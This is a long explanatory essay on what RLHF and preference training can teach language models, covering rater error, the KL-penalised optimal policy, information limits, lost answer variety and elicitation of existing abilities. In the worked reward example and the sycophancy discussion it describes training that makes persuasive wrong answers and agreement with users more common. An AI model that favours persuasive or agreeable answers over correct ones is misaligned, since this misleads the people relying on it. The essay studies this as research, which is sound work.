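Suppose a rater has to choose between two 40-step proofs, one of which contains a single false step. If the rater checks five random steps of the flawed proof, the chance of finding the error is one in eight. To be certain, the rater has to follow all 40 steps, which takes much of the skill needed to write the proof. Or suppose two answers disagree about whether a patient can safely combine two medicines. A rater without medical training can tell which answer is clearer, but would have to research the question and answer it themselves to find out which is right.

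The effect on training depends on whether raters pick the correct answer more than half the time. If they pick it 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a score gap of about 0.4 in favour of the correct answer, which a reward model can learn from enough comparisons. At 50%, the comparisons contain no information about which answer is correct. If the wrong answer reads so well that raters pick the correct one only 40% of the time, the gap is the same size but favours the wrong answer. Training then makes the mistake more common, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind makes the reward model score the wrong answer higher more reliably.

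Scientific publishing shows how hard judging can be, even for experts. In a May article for The Verge about AI-written research papers, Dzieza (2026) describes a test of Prism, OpenAI's tool for writing papers. In under 26 minutes, it analysed data on the ripening of eggplants and peppers, proposed a new statistical method and wrote a paper that surprised the researchers with its quality. Experts need far longer to vet such work. At the journal *Security Dialogue*, one paper passed at least ten editors and two rounds of peer review before the managing editor noticed a citation to an article that didn't exist. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that AI research tools sometimes invented data. Because the finished papers looked polished, this could be detected only by examining the whole workflow closely. A rater who judges long technical answers to train a model faces the same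 problem as these reviewers.

People can also find simple material hard to judge. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play the Atari game Qbert using contractors' comparisons of clips a second or two long. The agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because the clips were too confusing to judge.

### When the model never produces a better answer

Raters can teach a model only about differences between the answers they see. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, exactly one of two answers is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), and at least one of 25 answers is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)²⁵.

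| Chance of success per attempt | Exactly one of 2 answers correct | At least one of 25 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 2% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.25% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, more rating doesn't help because every comparison is between two wrong answers. The exact solution of RLHF's penalised objective has the same limit. It only multiplies each answer's starting probability, so it can't produce an answer whose starting probability is zero. Language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, but if a correct answer depends on an idea the model practically never produces, the answer's probability may be too small for it ever to appear in training.

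Comparing two failed attempts can still be useful. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so Christiano and colleagues' standard algorithm learned little from the game's score. Contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices did better than the one trained on the score. Human judgement was more useful in this case than an accurate automatic check because people rewarded progress that the score did not measure.

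A model can learn from human ratings before it succeeds at a task, as long as raters can see that some of its failures are closer to success than others. A failed proof may contain a useful first step that a rater can recognise, while a wrong answer about an obscure date usually contains nothing worth rewarding. If raters can't see any progress, people have to do more than choose between answers, for instance by writing a good answer for the model to imitate.

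### From crowd workers to lawyers and doctors

Human feedback was cheap in 2017. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and the contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. To rate summaries, Stiennon and colleagues hired people through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies. Developers now also pay lawyers, doctors and bankers for feedback.

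According to Dzieza, people in the industry began to worry around early 2025 that progress was levelling off. Training on grades from general workers had produced chatbots that sounded clever but made too many mistakes to be very useful. Developers responded by spending billions of dollars on professionals who could describe in detail what good work looks like in their fields. Suppliers such as Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI recruit these professionals and sell the resulting data.

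Many of the professionals write rubrics, which developers use to grade answers and reward the model. Others check the rubrics, grade answers against them or write the ideal answer to a prompt. Some also write out every step towards that answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Developers sometimes want rubrics only for prompts that their model fails, so workers have to invent such prompts, known as "stumpers". One worker who tried to stump models with requests for inventory dashboards said this was really hard.

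In what Mercor calls world-building, a group of lawyers, consultants or bankers plays the staff of an imaginary company. They get email accounts, calendars and chat apps, and produce a hundred or more documents about a project, such as a mining company's plan to enter the data-centre business. Another team then looks for tasks that a model fails in this simulated workplace, and writes rubrics and ideal answers for those tasks.

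An expert who writes an ideal answer and the reasoning behind it does much more than choose the better of two answers. Critics are right that the expert supplies the reasoning for that prompt, but the developer is paying for a model that can then handle similar prompts no expert has worked on.

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August. That averages about $133 each. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes the jobs as part-time contracts and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as clients. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates available. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and people who recently finished advanced degrees.

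Pay varies widely. Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody says experts earn up to $200 an hour, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*. Dzieza found copywriting work advertised from $45 an hour. On a project for Meta, about 5,000 people labelled Instagram videos for $21 an hour. Mercor ended that project in November 2025 and invited thousands of the workers to do the same job for $16 an hour.

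Foody also says developers need these contractors because companies such as Goldman Sachs don't want to hand over data that would help others automate their business. Developers instead hire people who used to work at such companies and know how the work is done. This is plausible, but Foody sells the contractors' labour and benefits if developers believe it. The amounts developers pay show that they expect the data to help, but not how much it helps.

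People across the industry told Dzieza about a similar cycle. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and buys a batch of data from chemists. The work stops while the developer measures the effect, then it may order something slightly different or move on to biology. Workers face sudden layoffs and changing deadlines as a result, which can affect the data. One retail expert, whose time for each task was cut from eight hours to three and a half, began asking ChatGPT and Copilot to help her write prompts that they couldn't answer, although the suppliers forbid workers to use AI. Some of the expert judgement that developers buy therefore comes partly from models.

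A worker with a master's degree in linguistics had written rubrics steadily for a year when, late in 2025, he noticed that the models were becoming harder to stump. He went from submitting three or four rubrics a week to one at best, and others on the project had the same experience. Dzieza concludes that the models had extracted the workers' know-how. That may be right, but the worker also said that the models could now find the right research even when he asked about little-known theories or Indigenous languages. Better search could explain that improvement just as well as anything the models had learned from his rubrics.

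## What optimising a preference score can change

Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise a score derived from raters' choices or experts' rubrics. A short formula describes the best possible policy for RLHF's penalised objective, and it shows how a flawed score can make right and wrong answers more common at the same time. The formula is much weaker evidence than it seems for some researchers' claim that preference training cannot add reasoning.

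### The policy that training aims for

Take a single prompt. The developer wants a probability π(y) for every possible answer y that makes this expression as large as possible:

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, making one answer more likely means taking probability from another. At the best policy no such transfer helps, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every answer. Its worth on answer y is the derivative of the expression:

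r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β

Setting this to the same constant for every answer and solving for π(y) gives the optimal policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities total 1. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising models' answers, gives this derivation and adds that the solution is unique because the objective has a single peak.

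Training reweights the answers that the starting model already gives. It multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z, the average of these factors over the starting model's answers. An answer therefore becomes more likely if its factor is above average. Training multiplies the odds between any two answers by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards.

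Nobody can compute Z for a real prompt because it is a sum over every possible text, so developers use reinforcement learning to approach π*. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) shows that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the policy's divergence from π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula covers RLVR.

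### One right answer and two wrong ones

Suppose the starting model answers a maths question in three ways. It gives a correct but terse answer 5% of the time, a wrong but persuasive one 25%, and a wrong and clumsy one 70%. The reward model has learned from raters who liked persuasive writing, so it scores the three answers 2, 2.5 and 0. With β at 1, the factors are about 7.4, 12.2 and 1. The table also shows what happens with a smaller β, and with a reward model that scores only the correct answer highly.

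| Answer | Before training | Flawed reward | Result, β = 1 | Result, β = 0.1 | Accurate reward | Result, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, terse | 5% | 2 | 9% | 0.1% | 3 | 51% |
| Wrong, persuasive | 25% | 2.5 | 74% | 99.9% | 0 | 13% |
| Wrong, clumsy | 70% | 0 | 17% | about 0% | 0 | 36% |

With the flawed reward and β at 1, the model's accuracy nearly doubles, but the probability of the persuasive wrong answer triples. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the second change. Both answers gain at the expense of the clumsy one. When β drops to 0.1, the half-point reward gap between the top two answers has a much larger effect, and the correct answer almost disappears. A weaker penalty therefore helps only if the reward ranks the best answers in the right order.

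*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a general version of this. Under the optimal policy, a trait becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with our factor exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers. Training can therefore spread a trait that raters don't value for its own sake. If answers that agree with the user also tend to be clearer, and raters reward clarity, agreement can become more common. Correctness spreads in the same way, so a rise in correct answers doesn't show that raters recognised the reasoning behind them.

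Now suppose the reward is accurate but the correct answer starts with a probability of one in a million. A reward of 3 with β at 1 multiplies its odds by about 20, which raises its probability to about two in 100,000, still too low for the model to solve the problem in practice.

### The argument that no new reasoning can appear

Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) generalise this limit in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*. They say a model has the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a probability above zero. Since reweighting can't raise a probability of zero, training with even a good reward model can't produce a line of reasoning that had zero probability in the starting model. They conclude that RLHF amplifies the reasoning patterns a model already has but doesn't create new ones.

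The support of a distribution is the set of answers with probability above zero, so we can call this the support argument. The KL penalty enforces the limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains that a policy cannot satisfy the penalty if it gives any probability to an answer outside the starting model's support, because the divergence would be infinite.

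The mathematics is correct, but it rules out almost nothing. A language model's last step, a function called softmax, turns its internal scores into probabilities that are all positive. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite answer therefore has some chance of appearing, unless the rules for generating text exclude it. Some software excludes the least likely tokens, but this setting doesn't change what the model has learned.

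This makes Lv and colleagues' definition too broad. An untrained network that gives each of 100,000 tokens the same probability would write a particular 1,000-token proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. That is above zero, so by the definition the network already has the capacity to prove the theorem. The definition also implies that no training can add a capacity, including the pre-training that Lv and colleagues treat as the source of the model's reasoning. A model should count as having a capacity only if it succeeds within a practical number of attempts, and reweighting can turn an answer that almost never appears into one that usually does.

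The effect also depends on the size of β. In the one-in-a-million example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the factor from 20 to about ten trillion, so the correct answer gets nearly all the probability. Some developers also replace the frozen reference model with the current policy from time to time, as NVIDIA's ProRL method does. If each round reached its optimum with β at 1, five rounds would raise the answer's probability from one in a million to about 77%. The formula itself therefore limits improvement only weakly. The need for the training algorithm to come across the answer before it can reinforce it is a much stronger limit.

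### How training reaches rare answers

In the formula, the probability of every answer can be set separately for each prompt, but real training repeatedly updates parameters that all prompts share. Training on one problem can therefore make a correct answer to another more likely before anyone has rewarded that answer.

A model that gets each step of a problem right 20% of the time will solve a ten-step problem about once in ten million attempts, so a developer would practically never see a success. But it will solve two-step problems of the same kind 4% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on those raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time. A 4.5-fold improvement on each step therefore makes the full solution over three million times as likely.

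Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters the connections in a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and asked for the path from the centre to a named endpoint. The model never sampled a correct path. They tried four training methods, including two that give credit for single steps and one that encourages varied attempts, none of which produced a success. They then made half of the training problems smaller, with five branches of five nodes, and the model learned to solve the large networks with no change to the algorithm. A model trained only on the small networks solved about 65% of the large ones, and a model trained on the mixture solved about 85%.

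The easier problems helped only if they required the same procedure as the large networks. A model trained with added networks that had only two branches learned to try two branches and then answer. Another, trained with added networks whose paths had only two nodes, learned to look up a single connection and never learned to backtrack. Neither model could solve the large networks.

The model probably already knew how to follow a branch and try another, since it sometimes solved the small networks, and in this sense training amplified what was there. But the support argument was supposed to show that the model couldn't acquire reasoning it lacked, and with training, the model went from no observed successes to solving most of the problems. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether solving these problems is enough or the individual steps must also be new.

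The rewards in that experiment came from an automatic check, but preference training can generalise too. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained by imitation with models trained on human feedback, using GPT-4 as the judge. The feedback-trained model did better on instructions similar to the training data. It also lost less of its performance than the imitation-trained model on prompts that chained several instructions together, which differed more from the training data. The study tested instruction following rather than solving hard problems, but it shows that the effect of preference training extends to prompts no rater has seen.

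Eight failed attempts at a problem are also a poor guide to whether a model will solve it during training. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 problems that a model had failed in all eight of its first attempts. The model trained without access to the correct answers, and by the end it had solved about 65% of the problems at least once. It could surely have solved some of these without the training, given more attempts, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time.

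Wu, Xuan and colleagues calculate that if a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is probably below about 0.037%, or one in 2,700. The true figure could be one in 3,000 or one in a billion. At one in 3,000, a developer with enough computing power can wait for a success and reinforce it, but at one in a billion, training will stall unless easier problems, partial credit or a worked example make success more likely. The support argument therefore holds only as a practical limit on learning rare answers.

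### One bit per comparison

A second argument starts from how little information raters provide. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so a dataset of 100,000 comparisons carries at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, about as much as a 2,000-word article in plain text. The 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected carry at most about 8 kilobytes. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* puts the feedback that Christiano and colleagues used to teach their simulated robot a backflip at around 900 bits, or 113 bytes.

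The real amount is lower because raters make mistakes. If a rater picks the better answer 75% of the time, and both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, each choice provides about 0.19 bits of information on which answer is better. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons provide less than 2.4 kilobytes.

Ordinary text gives a model much more information than preference comparisons do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model gains at most about 3 bits from each token during most of pre-training. On that estimate, 100,000 perfect comparisons carry about as much information as 33,000 tokens of text, a tiny fraction of the model's pre-training text.

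It seems to follow that preference training can't teach a model to reason, because the knowledge needed for reasoning wouldn't fit into a few kilobytes. If so, this also counts against Nelson's view that a model's good answers draw on its raters' judgement. Raters could not have passed on much of their reasoning in so little data, so the model's ability would have to come mostly from somewhere else.

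### Why a short rule can be enough

DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with only the rules of a game and no human games, played against itself and became better than any human player. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show what is wrong with counting only the information that goes in. The trained network is large and contains strategies that nobody gave it. Yet by the usual measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the learning algorithm and the rules are both simple to describe (the rules of Go fit on a page).

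The usual measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the best move in every Go position from the rules alone, so playing games would reveal nothing new. A real player can't work out all the consequences of the rules and learns a lot by exploring some of them. Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and show that computation can increase it.

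For RLHF, this means the size of the feedback limits how precisely raters can specify what they want, but not how much a model can learn by searching for answers that meet the specification. In the backflip example, the 113 bytes didn't contain the timing of every joint movement, which the robot learned through practice.

A reward model also doesn't have to learn its standard from nothing, because the language model it is copied from already represents many properties of texts. The comparisons only have to indicate which of these properties matter. Twenty perfectly informative bits are enough to pick one rule out of a million. The rule "each step must follow from the earlier ones" is very short, but a model that could apply it reliably could check proofs of any length. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin reach a compatible theoretical result. They accept that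 preferences arguably contain less information than numerical rewards, but prove that existing algorithms can learn from many kinds of preferences with little or no extra difficulty.

The comparison with Go breaks down in one important way, which is that a reward model can be wrong about answers unlike those it was fitted to. The rule for who has won a game of Go is right in every position AlphaZero's search can reach, including positions nobody has ever seen. A reward model is an estimate, fitted to the answers that raters happened to compare. If raters preferred sound proofs and those proofs also had numbered steps, a model that rewards soundness and one that rewards numbering may fit the comparisons equally well. More search would then lead to better proofs with the first model and neater numbering with the second, even though both were fitted to the same number of bits.

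So the most important question is whether the reward stays correct on answers that raters never saw. Kirk and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons of Reddit summaries. It predicted raters' choices with 75.8% accuracy on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news articles. This drop is small, especially since raters agree with one another less about the news summaries. But these summaries had been collected in advance, rather than found by a policy searching for high scores.

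Theory supports optimism only under certain conditions. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the gap between a policy's performance on its training data and on new data. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, so four times as much data would halve it. The result assumes a simple linear reward and data that cover the relevant features well enough. In the proof example, raters would have to see some sound proofs without numbering and some numbered proofs with errors.

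### Fewer kinds of answer

Reweighting can also make a model's answers more or less varied. In the worked example with the flawed reward, two answers sampled before training are of the same kind 56% of the time. After training, the figure is 58% with β at 1 and 99.7% with β at 0.1. Wu, Xuan and colleagues give an example in which variety increases. A model is right 10% of the time, and training multiplies the odds of the right answer by nine, so right and wrong answers become equally likely. Training makes answers less varied once the favoured answer is already common.

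To measure the effect, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had used, then trained it further with RLHF on the same team's comparisons. They had each version write 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, then compared the summaries' wording, their meaning (using another model that represents sentences as points in space), and how often they contradicted one another. The RLHF version's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the other version's, but contradicted one another about as often. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests that it had settled into a general style.

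The KL penalty is supposed to preserve this variety, but when Kirk and colleagues increased it, the summaries became both worse and less varied. The formula describes an optimum, which a real training run may not reach. But their result comes mainly from summarising, and they found no meaningful difference in their first tests on general instructions, perhaps because the measures work poorly on longer answers.

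An early post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, argued that there was no strong reason to expect RLHF to narrow a model's answers more than other fine-tuning does. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this on Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage for two versions with seven billion parameters, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

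| Stage | Think (reasons at length) | Instruct (answers directly) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | +4 | −5 |
| Left at the end | 38 | 34 |

For both versions, most of the loss of variety came from imitation. Think's fine-tuning answers came from two other models, which probably explains why its drop was so steep, and DPO then had little variety left to remove. Instruct learned from a broader set of sources, so it kept more variety through imitation and then lost more to DPO. A model trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of the base model's diversity, though it solved far fewer problems than the fully trained versions. The preference pairs in this study were not human comparisons, and some came from GPT models judging the answers, so the figures are better evidence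 of how DPO affects variety than of how human raters do.

Less variety can be good if the missing answers were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues checked for this by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On mathematics problems, between 57% and 64% remained, so the model was also reaching the right answer in fewer ways. In theory, a reward that only marks answers right or wrong can't explain this, because the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which keeps their proportions the same. The narrowing must come from other parts of the process, such as imitation, preferences about style, or training on a limited number of samples.

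The trade-off is clearest on open-ended tasks. An AI judge preferred stories by the final versions of both models to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the stories were much more alike. On questions about contested values, Think's answers lost 78% of their variety. Karouzos and colleagues warn that a model like this may present a single perspective where people legitimately disagree.

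The loss of variety in answers makes repeated sampling less useful for reasoning. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one. On a set of school mathematics problems, doing this with 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time on a single attempt, but its 16 answers were also nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most frequent answer made every model less accurate because their answers had converged on the misconception.

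## Eliciting an ability and adding a new one

Repeated sampling can also show what a model could do before a stage of training. Training elicits an ability if the model could already solve a problem some of the time and now solves it more reliably. It adds an ability if the model now solves problems it couldn't have solved before in any practical number of attempts. If preference training only elicits abilities, the reasoning came from earlier training rather than from the raters. If it adds abilities, the new reasoning could have come from the raters or from the model's own search for answers they would like.

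### One attempt or many

Researchers often measure ability with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training that raised its accuracy from 5% to 90% would make it far more useful without adding an ability in our sense. A single-attempt score can't distinguish this model from one that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, because the score would rise in the same way for both.

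A very large k has the opposite problem, because it counts lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. On a four-option multiple-choice question, ten random guesses have a 94% chance. As with the support argument, even an untrained model would eventually succeed.

A model's score on one attempt and its score on many attempts can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on 60 of them but lowers it to 0.1% on the other 40. Its score on one attempt rises from 5% to 54%, while its score on 64 attempts falls from 96% to about 62%. A developer with a program that can pick out a correct answer might prefer the old model, but someone asking a medical question will read a single answer and is better off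 with the new one. The practical number of attempts therefore depends on the use, and so does the line between eliciting an ability and adding one. Scores at several numbers of attempts are more informative than any single score, especially if someone also checks the model's working.

### What RLHF did to exam and benchmark scores

Most published comparisons of models before and after RLHF report only single attempts. The best known, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), tested GPT-4's base model and the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. After RLHF, scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15.

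| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 12 (school mathematics competition) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all 28 | | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The changes on single exams involve few questions, even where they look dramatic. The AMC 12 gain is three questions, and the microeconomics loss is four. The changes also show no clear pattern by subject, since calculus scores fell while chemistry scores rose.

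The two averages are probably so close because OpenAI began each prompt with similar questions and worked explanations. These led the base model to write an explanation before choosing a letter, as RLHF trains a chatbot to do. OpenAI didn't compare the two models on essays and other free responses, because its method there would have favoured the one that follows instructions. The result is good evidence that GPT-4's exam ability came from before RLHF. It is weaker evidence about what RLHF can do, because OpenAI did no training aimed at these exams. The base model had also already seen this kind of reasoning, because OpenAI had mixed practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks into its pre-training data.

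A year earlier, Ouyang and colleagues had found that RLHF made InstructGPT score lower than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They recovered much of the loss, but not all, by mixing web text into the last stage of training. Researchers came to call such losses an alignment tax.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, measured the effect separately for each type of task. They started from Tülu 2, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and trained it separately on different preference datasets. The table shows two of the runs that used PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF. One used human comparisons from Anthropic, and the other used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model judged the responses.

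| Stage | Factual knowledge | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.0 | 37.0 | 30.7 | 32.7 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| Then RLHF, human comparisons | 54.9 | 48.6 | 45.9 | 58.0 | 47.0 |
| Then RLHF, UltraFeedback | 56.0 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 71.5 | 54.4 |

Most of the gain in reasoning came from supervised fine-tuning. Preference training added less than a point with the human comparisons and about four points with UltraFeedback, and it barely changed factual knowledge. DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 37.7.

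Ivison and colleagues found that a larger reward model helped mathematics most. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 53% to 58%, while most other scores hardly changed. They also found that models trained with PPO were far more likely than those trained with DPO to write out their working without being shown examples, and suggest that this may explain the better reasoning scores. If so, the training elicited a procedure the model had already learned.

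### Newer comparisons, and what they mix together

Preference training has since produced bigger gains in mathematics. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 before and after its DPO stage. Accuracy rose from 76.0% to 84.2% on GSM8K and from 31.2% to 42.6% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. One coding score fell slightly. The two versions differ only in preference training, so it accounts for the gains, but the comparison doesn't show the effect of human judgement. GPT-4o had scored the answers, many of which came from much larger models, so Tülu 3 may partly have learned from those models' solutions.

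Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, isolated RLHF in another way, by applying it directly to base models with no supervised fine-tuning. They trained on about 7,500 ordinary chatbot requests. Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 36.6 to 55.2. The model probably learned to answer in the form the test expects, which the base model often failed to do. A reward model's scores for chat answers are very unlikely to have taught it enough law and biology to explain the gain.

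Many other comparisons set a base model against its finished version. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, did this for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each model saw the start of a simulated epidemic, when cases grew exponentially, and forecast cases up to 210 steps ahead. An intervention then made cases fall. The finished model's error was at least ten times the base model's in 41% of the epidemics at the smaller size and 63% at the larger. On series that grew steadily and never crashed, post-training made no such difference. More capable models tend to spot the exponential trend and follow it too far, and post-training apparently strengthened this tendency. But Merrill and colleagues point out that their comparison combines RLHF with the rest of post-training, so it can't show which stage made the forecasts worse.

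### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The strongest version of the elicitation view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training teaches it which format to use with people. If this is right, later training should need only a small number of examples.

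Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no RLHF. Most of these examples came from forums and how-to sites, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged the model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The researchers also read 50 of the model's answers and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt.

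These tests mostly measured whether people liked an answer to an everyday request. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether the same 1,000 examples would also prepare a model for mathematics. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on those examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it chose the first copy's 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24%, even though the first copy was wrong far more often.

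They then sorted the mistakes of models fine-tuned on more and more examples, again using GPT-4o as the judge. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Their experiment refutes the idea that a handful of examples is always enough. It is weaker evidence about where the reasoning came from, because they didn't sample the base model many times to see which problems it could already solve. Accuracy could rise slowly because the model is learning a new skill, or because it needs thousands of examples to use an existing one reliably. The study also tested supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF.

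Lambert takes a middle position in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He compares a base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, which a team builds before the season and then improves all year through aerodynamics. The average benchmark score of one model he worked on rose from 35 to 48 with most of its pre-training unchanged. He thinks most such gains come from drawing out abilities the model already had, but he rejects the word "superficial" because training a base model on some mathematics problems can improve its reasoning on many other tests.

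### How much of the change is on the surface

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model's last layer converts its internal representation of the text into a score for each possible next token. The researchers retrained only this layer in base versions of Llama 2 to match the token probabilities of the finished chat model. They reasoned that any improvement in the modified model must come from choosing different words.

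On average, the new last layer recovered 58% of the chat models' gain on GSM8K and 78% of their gain on questions about common misconceptions. It recovered all of the gain on tests for harmful and toxic answers.

In one of their examples, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new last layer, it began "To find the total cost" and multiplied each price by the right quantity, but wrongly added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model set out the problem in much the same way and got the correct total, $694.

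Chen and colleagues count the layout as superficial and the addition as deeper, but the example shows that the two are hard to separate. Once the model has written "To find the total cost", every later token depends on those words, and a model that sets out the multiplications is much more likely to do them. So the change of style improved the reasoning without teaching the model any arithmetic. The critics overlook this possibility when they suspect that feedback changes only the appearance of an answer.

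### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute has lasted because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "superficial". They replace these terms with a measure of task complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score on the task. A program that solves school word problems from scratch would have to be very long, because it would need to handle both English and arithmetic. A program that can use a pre-trained model's parameters may be short. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many hard tasks, access to a pre-trained model makes the program short.

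Nobody can compute the shortest program, so researchers built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Some programs contained a prompt with a few examples, others contained compressed training data, and others contained a small set of extra parameters for the model.

On their own, the pre-trained models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary image, raised it to 78.4%. Pre-training was necessary for such results. With the best program found for it, a version of Olmo 3 7B with random parameters solved 1.1% of the problems, compared with 67.6% for the pre-trained version.

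This strongly supports elicitation, but it also weakens the argument that raters' choices contain too little information to add a new ability. Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons could hold about fifteen times as much information as the 545-byte program. That doesn't show whether preference comparisons would ever identify such a program.

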